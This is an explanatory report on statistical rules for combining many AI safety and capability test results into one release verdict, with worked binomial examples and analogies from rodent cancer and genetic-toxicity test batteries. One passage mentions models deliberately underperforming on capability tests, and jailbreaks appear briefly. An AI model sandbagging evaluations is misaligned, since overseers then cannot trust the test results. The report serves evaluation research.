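# Combining many safety tests into one verdict on an AI model

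## Test suites, levels and the two kinds of error

A test suite is a set of tests that an evaluator runs on one AI model to inform one decision, usually whether to release the model and with what restrictions. Suites for the most capable models test for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and for harmful behaviour, such as carrying out requests that the developer forbids. Turning the dozens of resulting numbers into a single yes or no requires a decision rule, a stated way of combining the results into a verdict. Two reasonable rules can give opposite verdicts on the same numbers.

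Developers already make such combined judgements. Anthropic tested its model Claude Opus 4.8 for abilities related to chemical and biological weapons, for automated AI research and for high-stakes misalignment (roughly, harmful conduct that the developer did not intend). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) draws one overall conclusion from these results, that the model does not advance the frontier of capability beyond the company's most capable model. There is less guidance on drawing conclusions from results than on running tests. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from nine countries and the European Union, covers how to choose, run and debug tests but excludes how to interpret the results.

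### What a suite contains

The smallest unit is the attempt, which is one run of a model on one task or prompt. A prompt may be a single question, while a task may take an AI agent hours of work with software tools. A category groups the tests for one kind of harm or capability, such as self-harm or computer intrusion. Organisations use different terms. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science uses "trial" for an attempt and "testing run" for what this report calls a suite. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "evaluation suite" for a collection of tasks with one broad goal, which is closer to a category.

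A grader, which can be a person, a program or another AI model, decides whether each attempt succeeded or failed. Anthropic describes programs as cheap and reproducible, but they may reject a valid answer that takes an unexpected form. Models can grade open-ended answers, but their judgements vary between runs and need calibration against human ones. Grading by human experts is the standard for comparison, but it is slow and expensive.

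The grader's instructions also determine what counts as a failure, so a stricter grader can raise the failure rate without any change in the model. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), a model grader gives each response one label from a fixed list, and every label except "safe and coherent" counts as a failure. The measured failure rates are especially sensitive to where the grader draws the line between "safe and coherent" and "non-refusal", so the paper recommends an extra audit of borderline responses to harmful requests.

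Test suites mix capability tests, where a high score is a warning, with safety tests, where the warning is a high failure rate. A failure might be a harmful answer to a forbidden request. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how capability evaluators at Google DeepMind define tasks that represent the abilities needed for misuse, then see whether they can get the model to score highly on them. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 includes both kinds of test, covering the model's ability to exploit software vulnerabilities and its rate of harmless responses.

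An evaluator can't simply pool safety and capability tests, because a refusal counts differently in each. If a model declines to explain how to culture a pathogen, it passes a safety test, but in a capability test the refusal lowers its score and may hide knowledge it has. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report on practice among the large AI developers, therefore recommends checking whether low scores reflect refusals or deliberate underperformance rather than a lack of ability. Some developers keep versions of a model with reduced safety restrictions for this purpose, so the capability and safety results in one suite may come from slightly different versions of the model.

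### Levels and verdicts

A level is the score or failure rate at which a test counts against the model. To set one, Shah and colleagues first define the capability at which misuse could occur, then map it to a measurable score. For biological risks, the Frontier Model Forum describes human expert performance as a natural reference point: if a novice using the model still performs well below experts on key technical tasks, developers can take this as evidence that an important barrier to misuse remains.

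Some developers use more than one level for the same risk. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines critical capability levels, at which a model without protective measures may pose a heightened risk of severe harm, and sets lower alert thresholds. When a model crosses an alert threshold, Google examines it more closely to estimate how near it is to the critical level, with outside experts where needed.

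The same framework outlines a decision rule. If the assessment indicates that a model has reached none of the levels, Google deems its risk acceptable for further development and deployment. Google then clears the model, meaning it concludes from the test results that every measured risk is below its level. Google acknowledges that its assessments often involve some subjective analysis, and its alert thresholds can draw on expert judgement as well as scores. A purely mechanical rule therefore simplifies what companies do, but its error rates can be calculated, which is hard to do for a committee's judgement.

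### Sampling error in one category

Take a category of 100 prompts, with one attempt at each, and a model whose true failure rate in the category is 2%. The true rate is the share of failures that the model would show over the whole population of prompts of that kind. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the prompts in a test as a random draw from such a population, which nobody observes in full. A different draw would give a somewhat different result. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation, and for pass-or-fail results with true rate p and n independent prompts it is

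SE = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.02 × 0.98/100) = 0.014,

or 1.4 percentage points. That is large beside a rate of 2%. In counts, the model fails two prompts on average, but in about 13% of runs it fails none. In about 95% of runs the count lies between zero and four, and in the remaining 5% it is five or more.

An evaluator sees only one such count and must estimate the true rate from it. The usual method puts the measured rate into the formula and takes 1.96 standard errors on either side as a 95% interval. With two failures in 100, the interval runs from −0.7% to 4.7%, which includes impossible negative rates. With no failures, the interval has zero width, as if the evaluator knew the true rate exactly. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the method on simulated data with known true rates. With 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true rate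 only 92.5% of the time.

They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, a formula designed for pass-or-fail data. For two failures in 100 prompts, the Wilson interval runs from about 0.6% to 7.0%, so if the level is 5%, the model could be acceptable or unacceptable.

Part of the variation comes from the choice of prompts and part from the model itself, since language models usually pick their words with some randomness. According to *evalci* (2026), which presents a statistics library for comparing models, one model's scores on two runs of the same test can differ by more than the reported gap between two different models. Miller shows that more attempts at each prompt reduce the variation from the model but not the variation from the choice of prompts. More attempts also help to find prompts on which the model fails only occasionally. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language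 Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports that such prompts look the same as reliably safe ones when the evaluator tries each three times or fewer.

The figure of 1.4 points also holds only if the prompts are unrelated. If a category contains 20 rewordings of each of five requests, a model that fails one wording will probably fail others of the same request, so the 100 attempts provide less information than 100 unrelated prompts would. Miller found that correcting for related questions made the standard error about three times as large on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage.

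### False alarms and missed dangers

Because measured rates vary, a decision rule can go wrong in two ways. A false alarm is a verdict that a model is dangerous when all its true rates are acceptable. A missed danger is a verdict that a model is safe when at least one of its true rates is unacceptable. Both terms refer to the verdict on the whole model, not the result of a single test.

Statistics textbooks call the two errors type 1 and type 2. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) applies these terms to an AI system whose failure rate must meet a required limit. Its starting hypothesis is that the true rate is about half the limit. Rejecting this hypothesis when it is true is a type 1 error, here a false alarm, and accepting it when it is false is a type 2 error, here a missed danger. The tolerable probability the tester chooses for each error determines the number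 of test cases. The numbered names are easy to confuse because they swap if the tester starts from the hypothesis that the system is dangerous, while "false alarm" and "missed danger" keep their meaning.

A test gives a false positive when its measured result reaches the level even though the true rate is acceptable. When there are many tests, a third quantity is needed, the family-wise error rate, which is the probability of at least one false positive among them. Researchers often set a ceiling for this rate before they see any data. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) sets it at 0.05 for one of its procedures, which allows for up to ten novel types of behaviour.

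The family-wise error rate equals the probability of a false alarm if all the true rates are acceptable and the rule flags the model on any single positive test. Otherwise, the two can differ. For example, if the rule requires two positive tests, one false positive is not enough to cause a false alarm.

### Existence claims and rate claims

The verdict on a model rests on two kinds of claims about it, which need different evidence. An existence claim is that the model can do something, or has done it at least once under stated conditions. For example, a model broke into a simulated company network in at least one of 50 attempts.

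A rate claim is about how often the model does something under stated conditions. In Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, for example, Claude Opus 4.1 gave harmless responses to 98.76% (± 0.29%) of requests that violated the company's policy, which is a failure rate of 1.24%.

A claim about a failure rate includes the conditions under which it was measured. The requests to Opus 4.1 were only in English, and its failure rate was 1.55% in standard mode and 0.94% when it reasoned at length before answering. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that a harm rate depends on how the evaluator tried to elicit the harm, the scoring rule, the assumed attacker and the sampling method, as well as on the model.

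The number of attempts affects the two kinds of claim differently. Anthropic distinguishes an agent's success rate on a task from the probability that it succeeds at least once in k attempts. That probability rises with k even when the success rate stays constant. Similarly, a model that fails 2% of the time, independently on each attempt, has an 87% chance of failing at least once in 100 attempts. An evaluator can therefore confirm a genuine failure in a model that has a low failure rate.

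### A suite with 20 categories

An invented suite makes it possible to compare decision rules on equal terms. It is a safety suite with 20 categories of 100 prompts each, so one run consists of 2,000 attempts. A true failure rate of 5% or more in any category is unacceptable, and a category counts against the model when the evaluator records five or more failures in its 100 prompts. Two models take the test:

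| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True failure rate in 19 categories | 2% | 2% |
| True failure rate in the remaining category | 2% | 8% |
| Correct verdict | Safe | Dangerous |
| Error that a rule can make | False alarm | Missed danger |

The evaluator sees only the counts, not these true rates. In Model B's bad category the standard error is about 2.7 percentage points, so some runs will record fewer than five failures there. One of Model B's 19 acceptable categories may also reach five failures by chance. A verdict of danger would still be correct, but the evaluator might look for the problem in the wrong category.

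All prompts in the suite are independent of one another, and so are the categories unless stated otherwise. The second assumption is a simplification, because in a real model one weakness in training could raise the failure rate in several categories at once, and one faulty grader could distort the results in many of them in the same direction.

The simplest rule flags a model when the failure rate in any category reaches the level. An averaging rule compares the mean failure rate across all 20 categories with the level. Evaluators can also require several tests to count against the model before they flag it. Or they can use a low alert threshold to pick out suspicious categories, then flag the model only if a second test confirms the result.

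## Flagging a model when any test exceeds the level

If one test is enough to flag a model, good results in 19 categories can't offset a severe failure in the twentieth, and the evaluator can name the category responsible. Google clears a model only if it has reached none of the levels, which implies a rule of this kind. However, every test added to a suite gives an acceptable model another chance to fail by accident.

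### The chance of at least one false positive

Suppose a suite has m independent tests, each with probability a of a false positive. A single test avoids a false positive with probability 1 − a, and all m tests avoid one with probability (1 − a)^m. The family-wise error rate is the remainder:

P(at least one false positive) = 1 − (1 − a)^m.

Model A in the invented suite has a true failure rate of 2% in every category. The binomial distribution gives the probability of each possible count of failures in 100 independent attempts at that rate. The probabilities of zero, one, two, three and four failures are 13.3%, 27.1%, 27.3%, 18.2% and 9.0%, which add up to 94.9%. The remaining 5.1% is the chance that a category "trips", meaning that it records the five failures needed to count against the model. Across 20 categories,

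1 − (1 − 0.051)^20 = 0.65.

The rule therefore raises a false alarm on Model A in about 65% of runs, although all its true rates are well below the unacceptable 5%. On average, one category per run exceeds the level. The chance of a false alarm would be 23% with five such categories and 93% with 50. The rule gives developers who want a clean result a reason to run fewer tests, although a safety rule should encourage testing.

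The false-alarm rate depends less on the total number of categories than on how many could plausibly trip. If a category's true failure rate is 0.2%, five failures in 100 attempts occur by chance about twice in a million runs. A model with five categories at 2% and 15 at 0.2% would therefore trigger a false alarm in about 23% of runs, the same as if the suite had only the first five. A model with a true rate of 4% in every category is still acceptable, but each category trips 37% of the time and the rule flags the model in practically every run. An evaluator who quotes a false-alarm rate must therefore say which acceptable model the rate applies to.

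Under this rule, only the highest of the 20 measured rates affects the verdict, and the highest of many noisy estimates is usually too high. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the largest of 20 is on average 1.87 standard errors above the true rate. For Model A, that is 2% plus 1.87 × 1.4 points, or about 4.6%. The exact binomial calculation gives 5.0%, because small counts can fall further above their average than below it. So in an average run, Model A's worst category records five failures, which is just enough to flag the model.

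The worst category's measured rate is therefore a poor estimate of its true rate. For Model A, it is about two and a half times too high on average. Fresh prompts in that category would most likely produce a lower rate, which is the reason to retest.

### When tests rise and fall together

The calculation so far assumes independent tests. Scores can be correlated if, for example, the evaluator uses some of the same prompts in two categories, because an unlucky draw of prompts then raises both scores. If all 20 categories were perfectly correlated, they would amount to one test, and Model A's false-alarm rate would fall from 65% to 5.1%. If they formed five groups of four, with perfect correlation inside each group and none between groups, the rate would be 23%. With a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of scores, a normal approximation gives a rate of about 34%.

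Correlation doesn't change the average number of false positives, which remains one per run, but it concentrates them in fewer runs. Under perfect correlation, Model A passes every category in 95% of runs and exceeds the level in all 20 in the other 5%. An evaluator who saw all 20 categories exceed the level together might treat the results as 20 separate pieces of evidence, even though they all came from one chance event.

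An evaluator can rarely measure these correlations from a single run. The union bound avoids the need to, because it holds whatever the dependence between tests:

P(at least one false positive) ≤ a₁ + a₂ + … + aₘ.

The sum on the right counts a run with three false positives three times, while the probability on the left counts it once, so the sum is never smaller. For Model A, the sum is 20 × 0.051, or 1.02, which is useless as a bound because no probability exceeds 1. The bound is useful when each test has a very small chance of a false positive.

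A shared bias is more serious than shared chance because it changes a itself, and adjusting for the number of tests doesn't correct the bias. If the grader wrongly marks one in every 100 safe responses as a failure, Model A's measured rate rises from 2% to about 3% in every category. Each category then exceeds the level about 18% of the time, and the false-alarm rate rises from 65% to about 98%.

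### The price of a stricter level

The obvious remedy is to require more failures before a category triggers a flag. The table shows the effect on Model A and on Model B, whose bad category has a true failure rate of 8%.

| Failures needed in 100 attempts | An acceptable category trips | Rule flags Model A | Model B's bad category trips | Rule flags Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.1% | 65% | 91% | 97% |
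| 6 | 1.5% | 27% | 82% | 87% |
| 7 | 0.4% | 8% | 70% | 72% |
| 8 | 0.09% | 2% | 55% | 56% |

Raising the threshold from five failures to eight nearly eliminates false alarms on Model A, but the rule then misses Model B in 44% of runs instead of 3%. The 3% is low partly by luck. With the threshold at five, about 6% of runs flag Model B only because an acceptable category triggers the rule when the bad one does not.

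Statisticians usually set the stricter level by first choosing a ceiling on the family-wise error rate. The Bonferroni correction divides this ceiling by the number of tests, so a 5% ceiling across 20 tests allows 0.25% for each. By the union bound, the family-wise rate then stays within 5% however the tests depend on each other. The Šidák correction instead solves the formula for independent tests and allows slightly more per test, 0.256%. Both corrections give the same level here because failures come in whole numbers. Seven failures have a probability of 0.4%, which is too high under either correction, so the level moves to eight. By the union bound, Model A's false-alarm rate is then at most 1.9%, even if the tests are correlated.

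Holm's method is generally less strict than Bonferroni's. It ranks the tests by p-value, smallest first, compares the first with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Its first comparison is the same as Bonferroni's, so if one positive test is enough to flag the model, both methods always give the same verdict. Holm's method helps only with identifying further categories after one test is positive.

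These corrections come from fields where a positive result has a different consequence. *Adjusting for Multiple Comparisons* (2020) describes how the Office of Evaluation Sciences, a US government unit that evaluates public policies, applies them. The unit limits the chance of any false positive to 5% across all the tests that support a single policy decision. It uses Holm's method when outcomes are uncorrelated and repeated simulation when they are correlated, and it doesn't correct for tests that its analysis plan labels exploratory. Grouping tests by decision suits AI testing well, since the tests in a suite also support one decision. But in policy evaluation a false positive can lead a government to adopt a useless policy, so a correction is the cautious choice. In a safety suite a positive result counts against release, so the same correction makes it easier for a dangerous model to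 pass.

With a fixed number of prompts, reducing one error increases the other, but running more prompts can reduce both. With 400 prompts per category and the level still at 5% (20 failures), the false-alarm rate for Model A falls below 1%, and the bad category in Model B is flagged about 99% of the time.

### Raw scores and confidence bounds

The rule so far flags a model when the measured rate, or raw score, in any category reaches 5%. An evaluator could instead compare the 5% level with the lower end of a confidence interval, which makes a flag less likely, or with the upper end, which makes one more likely.

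If a category is flagged only when the lower bound reaches 5%, flagging requires strong evidence that the true rate is unacceptable. Under the 95% Wilson interval, that takes ten failures in 100 attempts. Model A then triggers a false alarm in fewer than one run in a thousand, but Model B's bad category is flagged in only 28% of runs. If a category is instead flagged whenever the upper bound reaches 5%, it passes only with strong evidence that the true rate is below 5%. One failure in 100 attempts is then enough to flag it, since the Wilson interval extends to 5.4%. Model B's bad category is almost always flagged, but each of Model A's categories has an 87% chance of being flagged, and the model has practically no chance of passing all 20. Evaluators who want to use the upper bound need far more than 100 attempts per category.

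A rule based on confidence bounds still needs a correction for the number of tests. With a 95% interval, the lower bound has a roughly 2.5% chance of lying above the true rate, and this can happen in any of the 20 categories. If a model's true failure rate is just under 5% in every category, the lower-bound rule raises a false alarm in about 44% of runs. Limiting the overall chance of a false alarm to 5%, by dividing that 5% equally among the 20 categories, would raise the number of failures needed to flag a category from 10 to 13. Model B's bad category would then be flagged only 6% of the time.

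The level of eight failures works poorly for the same borderline models. It is based on an acceptable model that fails 2% of the time. A model with a true failure rate of 4% on every test is also acceptable, but this level still flags it in 62% of runs. A correction controls false alarms only for models at least as safe as the one used in the calculation.

### Tumour sites in rodent cancer studies

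Nobody has an independent record of which AI models are acceptable, so it is hard to establish how often such rules raise false alarms in practice. Toxicologists have used similar rules for decades, and for some of their tests they know the right answer from another source.

In a standard rodent cancer study, rats and mice of both sexes receive a chemical for most of their natural lives. Pathologists then compare their tumours with those in untreated animals. *Sources of Variability in Rodent Carcinogenicity Studies* (Haseman, Huff and colleagues, 1989) describes examinations of as many as 30 to 40 organ and tissue sites. It reports an estimated 47–50% chance that at least one tumour type shows a statistically significant increase in the high-dose group by accident. "Significant" here means that chance would produce such a difference less than 5% of the time.

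An earlier analysis by Haseman's group examined 18 long-term studies in which researchers had kept two control groups in separate parts of the animal room. Neither group received the chemical, so any significant difference between them was a false alarm about a chemical effect, although conditions in the room could have caused it. Haseman and colleagues recount that the number of significant differences was close to the number expected by chance.

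The estimate of 47–50% is well below the 99.8% that the formula for independent tests gives for 120 comparisons (thirty sites in two sexes of two species), each with a 5% chance of a false positive. The main reason, according to a statistics volume from IARC, the World Health Organization's cancer research agency, is that organs with low natural tumour rates hardly contribute to the overall error rate. With 50 treated animals and 50 controls, a one-sided exact test at the 5% level can't give a significant result unless at least five animals have the tumour, which seldom happens by chance where tumours are rare. The 47–50% is about what 12 to 14 independent tests would produce if each had the full 5% chance of error. Similarly, test categories in which an AI model almost never fails add little to the overall chance of a false flag.

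The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Aspects of the Design, Analysis, and Interpretation of Chronic Rodent Carcinogenicity* (2001), a non-binding draft guidance, counts a drug as positive if one or more tumour types show a significant effect in any combination of species and sex. To limit false alarms, the agency's statisticians used a rule from Haseman that requires an increase to be significant at the 5% level for rare tumours, those found in 1% or fewer of untreated animals, and at the 1% level for more common ones.

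This rule gave an overall false-positive rate of 7–8% in Haseman's original study, compared with 47–50% when every test used a 5% level. The rate was 10–11% in a second study, which used more recent data with higher background tumour rates. When FDA statisticians applied the rule to tests for a trend across several doses, the false-positive rate roughly doubled, so they halved the levels to 2.5% for rare tumours and 0.5% for common ones. This brought the overall rate back to around 10%, which they consider appropriate for drug regulation.

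An AI evaluator could also use different levels for different categories. In a category where acceptable models fail 0.5% of the time, five failures in 100 attempts occur by chance in about 0.02% of runs, so there is little reason to raise the level to eight. The stricter level is useful only in categories where acceptable models fail more often. The evaluator would need results from earlier models to identify those categories, much as FDA uses records of past control animals to classify tumours. FDA's records must come from comparable studies, and the evaluator's earlier results would likewise need to come from the same prompts and grader.

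A dispute over the herbicide glyphosate shows how much a conclusion can depend on how analysts handle multiple tests. In 2015 IARC declared that there was sufficient evidence that glyphosate causes cancer in animals. Crump, Crouch and colleagues (2020), in *Accounting for Multiple Comparisons in Statistical Analysis of the Extensive Bioassay Data*, reanalysed ten rodent studies with a permutation test, which repeatedly shuffles the dose labels among the animals and reruns every tumour comparison. This shows how extreme the strongest result tends to be when dose has no effect. Because each animal keeps its own set of tumours, the test also accounts for correlation between tumour types. In two versions of the test, the probability that chance alone would produce a strongest result at least as extreme as the real one was 0.26 and 0.17. Crump and colleagues found no strong evidence that glyphosate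 causes cancer in animals, and they attribute their disagreement with IARC mainly to its failure to account for the number of tumour types tested.

*A comprehensive analysis of the animal carcinogenicity data for glyphosate* used 13 studies and reached a different result. Of 496 statistical evaluations, 41 were significant at the 5% level, where chance would produce about 25 at most. The paper puts the probability that all 41 were false positives at 0.001. The choice of test can't fully explain the difference. This analysis counts significant results, while the strongest-result test considers only the most extreme one, but Crump and colleagues also counted results at the 5% level and obtained probabilities of 0.08 and 0.12. The two papers also drew on different numbers of studies. Both kinds of test require all the results, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation for an AI model if its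 developer publishes only the categories that exceeded the level.

### Batteries of tests for genetic damage

Long animal studies are expensive, so toxicologists first screen chemicals with shorter laboratory tests for DNA damage, many of them on bacteria or cultured cells. FDA guidance recommends a battery, or set, of these tests because no single test can detect every relevant agent. The same argument supports testing AI models in many categories. In 1978, *An evaluation of 6 short-term tests for detecting organic chemical carcinogens* described a drawback of using several tests. If the tests disagree and no one knows which performs best for that class of chemical, people are likely to treat any positive result as a sign of a carcinogen, which is likely to increase false positives.

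Kirkland and colleagues measured the effect in 2005, using rodent cancer studies to determine which chemicals were carcinogens. According to a later review, *Key Challenges and Opportunities Associated with the Use of In Vitro Models*, they evaluated a battery of three tests on more than 700 chemicals. The battery detected 93% of the rodent carcinogens, but about 80% of the 177 non-carcinogens also tested positive in at least one test.

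A positive result from the battery therefore carried little information, because carcinogens were only about 1.16 times as likely as non-carcinogens to produce one (93% against 80%). Negative results in all the tests were more useful, since about 20% of non-carcinogens had them, compared with 7% of carcinogens.

The number of tests can't explain so many false alarms. Three independent tests with a 5% false-positive chance would flag only 14% of harmless chemicals. To reach 80%, each would need a false-positive chance of about 42%. The individual tests were the problem. In their report on a 2006 workshop about the tests, Kirkland, Pfuhler and colleagues (2007) call the frequency of irrelevant positives in tests on mammalian cells "remarkably high and unacceptable". The workshop looked for the cause in how laboratories ran the tests. According to the review, participants recommended cells with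 working p53 (a protein that helps protect cells from the effects of DNA damage) and intact DNA repair, lower maximum concentrations, and less toxicity to the cells.

This kind of false positive would probably recur if the laboratory repeated the test, because the chemical does damage those cells under those conditions. The same problem arises in AI evaluation when a category's prompts or grader cause harmless behaviour to be counted as failure. More attempts would measure the wrong quantity more precisely, and a Bonferroni correction wouldn't fix the flaw because it only accounts for random variation.

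Adding a test is worthwhile only if it catches dangers that the others miss. *Prediction of chemical carcinogenicity in rodents from in vitro genetic toxicity assays* (1987) compared four widely used tests on 73 chemicals already tested in two-year rodent studies. Each test agreed with the rodent result for about 60% of the chemicals, and the study found no evidence that the tests complemented one another. If any positive result counts, a test that provides no new information still adds its own false positives. Toxicologists are still examining such overlaps. A presentation published by the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA, 2025) describes a search of five database reviews for substances that the standard bacterial test misses but a gene-mutation test on live rodents detects. It also raises the question of whether a gene-mutation test on mammalian cells would detect them.

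The 80% and 47–50% figures can't serve as estimates for AI suites. Kirkland's figure is a share of many chemicals with known rodent results. There is no comparable collection of AI models known to be safe, and models from one developer may share training data and weaknesses. Even in toxicology the reference is imperfect, since a chemical that is harmless to rodents might harm people. Rodent studies also compare treated animals with an untreated control group, and each error rate refers to that comparison. An AI safety test usually compares a model with a fixed level, so its false-positive chance depends on the true rate the evaluator assumes for an acceptable model.

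Toxicologists and AI evaluators also face different costs for collecting more data. FDA estimated that a standard two-year animal study cost one to two million dollars and took three years or more, so toxicologists mostly had to adjust their levels and accept the loss in detection. An AI evaluator can often add several hundred prompts to a category at little cost, which reduces both kinds of error at once. This is much less practical when tasks occupy an AI agent for hours or a human expert must grade each answer.

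## Averaging across categories

An averaging rule draws on all 2,000 attempts in the invented suite instead of one noisy category. Random errors in different categories partly cancel, so the mean failure rate has a smaller standard error than the rate in a single category:

SE of the mean = 1.4/√20 = 0.31 percentage points.

Under averaging, Model A would trigger a false alarm only if its measured average reached 5%, almost ten standard errors above its true average of 2%, which practically never happens. The any-category rule raised a false alarm on the same model in 65% of runs.

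An average also lets readers rank models, because its formula fixes how much each category counts. With 20 separate rates, one model usually looks better than another in some categories and worse in others, so readers have to decide how to weigh the categories before they can rank the two.

The errors cancel this way only if they are independent. If the errors in every pair of categories had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the mean would still be about 1.0 point. A grader's bias doesn't cancel at all if it affects every category equally.

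### How much an average can hide

Suppose Model C fails 2% of the time in 19 categories and 60% of the time in the last. Its average is

(19 × 2% + 60%)/20 = 4.9%,

which passes a 5% level. Since 4.9% is so close to the level, sampling error flags Model C in about 42% of runs and clears it in the other 58%. If the bad category failed 40% of the time instead, the rule would clear the model in more than 99% of runs.

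In general, let m be the number of categories, L the level and b the failure rate in all categories but one. The average reaches the level only when the remaining category's failure rate reaches

x = L + (m − 1)(L − b).

With L at 5% and b at 2%, each additional category adds three percentage points to the failure rate that averaging can hide in one bad category. That rate can reach almost 17% in a suite of five categories, 32% in a suite of ten and 62% in a suite of 20. With 33 or more categories, a model could fail every prompt in one category and still have a true average below 5%. The averaging rule therefore becomes too lenient as categories are added, whereas the any-category rule became too strict.

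Lowering the threshold for the average doesn't help much, because the average combines results from the bad category with 1,900 attempts from other categories. Model B, with one category at 8%, has a true average of 2.3%, only about one standard error above Model A's 2.0%. Flagging any average of 2.5% or more would raise a false alarm on Model A in about 7% of runs and catch Model B in about 29%. The any-category rule with a threshold of seven failures has a similar false-alarm rate, 8%, but catches Model B in 72% of runs.

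### Equal weights and weights by prompt

A weighted average multiplies each category's rate by a weight, with all the weights adding up to one. If the bad category has weight w, the average reaches the level when that category's failure rate is

x = b + (L − b)/w.

In a 20-category suite with equal weights, w is one twentieth, which gives the 62% above. To flag Model B, which fails 8% of the time in its bad category, the evaluator would have to give that category half the total weight.

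Many evaluators divide the total number of failures by the total number of prompts instead of choosing weights, so each category's weight is its share of the prompts. If the bad category had 500 prompts and the others 100 each, the average would reach 5% once that category failed about 16% of the time. If it had only 20 prompts, even a 100% failure rate would leave the average below 5%. The number of prompts in a category often depends on how easy they were to write, which has little to do with how important the harm is.

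Weighting by prompt also means the verdict can change even if the model stays the same. A model that fails 70% of prompts in one category and 2% in each of the other 19 has an average failure rate of 5.4%, which is too high to pass. If the evaluator adds a total of 500 prompts to those 19 categories, the average drops to 4.7% and the model passes.

### Weights by real-world frequency

Another option is to weight each category by how often users ask for that kind of content. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% reduce safety to pass-or-fail rates. They propose the adjustment

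calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence.

They took refusal rates for 20 models from AIR 2024, a safety benchmark, and prevalences from WildChat, a collection of about a million real user queries to chatbots. The results for Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, are:

| Category | Refusal rate on the benchmark | Share of real queries | Expected unrefused queries per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
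| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 7 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 120 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 1,150 |

These figures come from the paper's appendix. A table in the main text swaps the results for violence and sexual content, but multiplying out the formula confirms the appendix version. The failure rates for self-harm and sexual content differ by a factor of nine, and the calibrated frequencies by a factor of about 1,000.

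The method of Yu and colleagues preserves the ranking of models within one category, because it multiplies every model's failure rate by the same prevalence. Adding the categories together can change the ranking, although Yu and colleagues state that their method preserves it. On a plain average of the four categories, Claude 3 Opus refuses 85.1% of prompts and Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, refuses 82.9%. When the categories are weighted by prevalence, Opus has about 2,000 unrefused queries per 100,000 and Llama has about 1,370. The order reverses because Opus refuses fewer of the prompts about sexual content.

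Weighting categories by frequency can hide rare harms even more than weighting them equally. In the sum of these four categories, sexual content has 86% of the weight and self-harm has 0.7%. If Claude 3 Haiku complied with every self-harm prompt instead of about 2% of them, its total would rise by less than 4%, and it would still rank second among the 20 models.

The estimates are also rough. Yu and colleagues caution that WildChat has sampling bias and present the method as a way to see orders of magnitude. The method also assumes that models refuse real queries as often as benchmark prompts in the same category, but many real queries with sexual content may give a model no reason to refuse. A total per 100,000 queries can't be compared with a 5% level, so the evaluator needs to set a new level.

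Weighting by use can also turn a comparison of models into a comparison of their popularity. In a separate illustration, Yu and colleagues tested how chatbots respond to teenagers in mental-health scenarios. In scenarios about suicide attempts, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 both gave below-standard responses 12.5% of the time. The estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as large for the OpenAI model, mainly because the calculation assigned OpenAI's platform a 59% share of use and Anthropic's 3%. This estimate is useful to a public health agency deciding where to look first, but it is a poor basis for clearing a model, since a dangerous model with few users would score well.

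### Weights by severity

Severity weights can restore the importance of rare harms. Yu and colleagues extend their formula to

expected harm = failure rate × prevalence × severity.

If categories are weighted by their prevalence in WildChat, self-harm needs a severity weight about 120 times that of sexual content for equal failure rates in the two categories to contribute equally to the total. The verdict then depends on who chose the severity weights and why. Of the 210 benchmarks in the review, 36 distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled justification for the levels.

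In their worked example, Yu and colleagues measure severity in dollars. They start with GPT-4 Turbo's 0.6% failure rate on copyright-related requests that use jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's restrictions). They multiply this rate by the share of such queries, the chance that an infringement leads to a lawsuit, the number of queries on a medium-sized platform and a typical damages award of about $31,600. The result is on the order of $10,000 a year. No data exist for the share of jailbreak queries that concern copyright, so the calculation uses the share of all jailbreak queries, about 1%.

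The typical award is a mean on a logarithmic scale, which gives less weight to severe cases. Expected liability depends on the ordinary mean, which large awards raise more. If the awards are log-normally distributed with the spread the paper reports, the ordinary mean is roughly 13 times as high. Yu and colleagues do calculate a high-severity case, with an award of $2.9 million, which increases the annual figure about a hundredfold.

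### Other ways to summarise the same results

An evaluator who wants one number with less dilution has several alternatives. Some use the pass rate, the share of attempts without a failure.

- The minimum is the lowest pass rate in any category. A rule that flags the model when the minimum falls to 95% is the any-category rule under another name.
- The mean of the worst few categories, here the worst three, ignores the rest.
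- The geometric mean multiplies the 20 pass rates together and takes the twentieth root. A very low pass rate reduces it more than it reduces an ordinary average.
- An average with a floor requires an acceptable average and also a minimum pass rate in each category, here more than 90%.

The table gives the share of runs in which each rule flags each model, with 100 prompts per category.

| The rule flags the model when | Model A (2% in every category) | Model B (one category at 8%) | Model C (one category at 60%) |
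|---|---|---|---|
| The average failure rate reaches 5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 42% |
| The geometric mean of pass rates falls to 95% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 98% |
| The mean of the worst three failure rates reaches 5% | 19% | 78% | 100% |
| The minimum pass rate falls to 95% | 65% | 97% | 100% |
| The average reaches 5% or any category reaches 10% | under 0.1% | 28% | 100% |

The geometric mean catches Model C but still allows one category to fail about 47% of the time, compared with 62% for the ordinary average. It works only with pass rates, because a single category with no failures would bring the geometric mean of failure rates to zero, which would look like perfect safety. Model A has at least one such category in 94% of runs.

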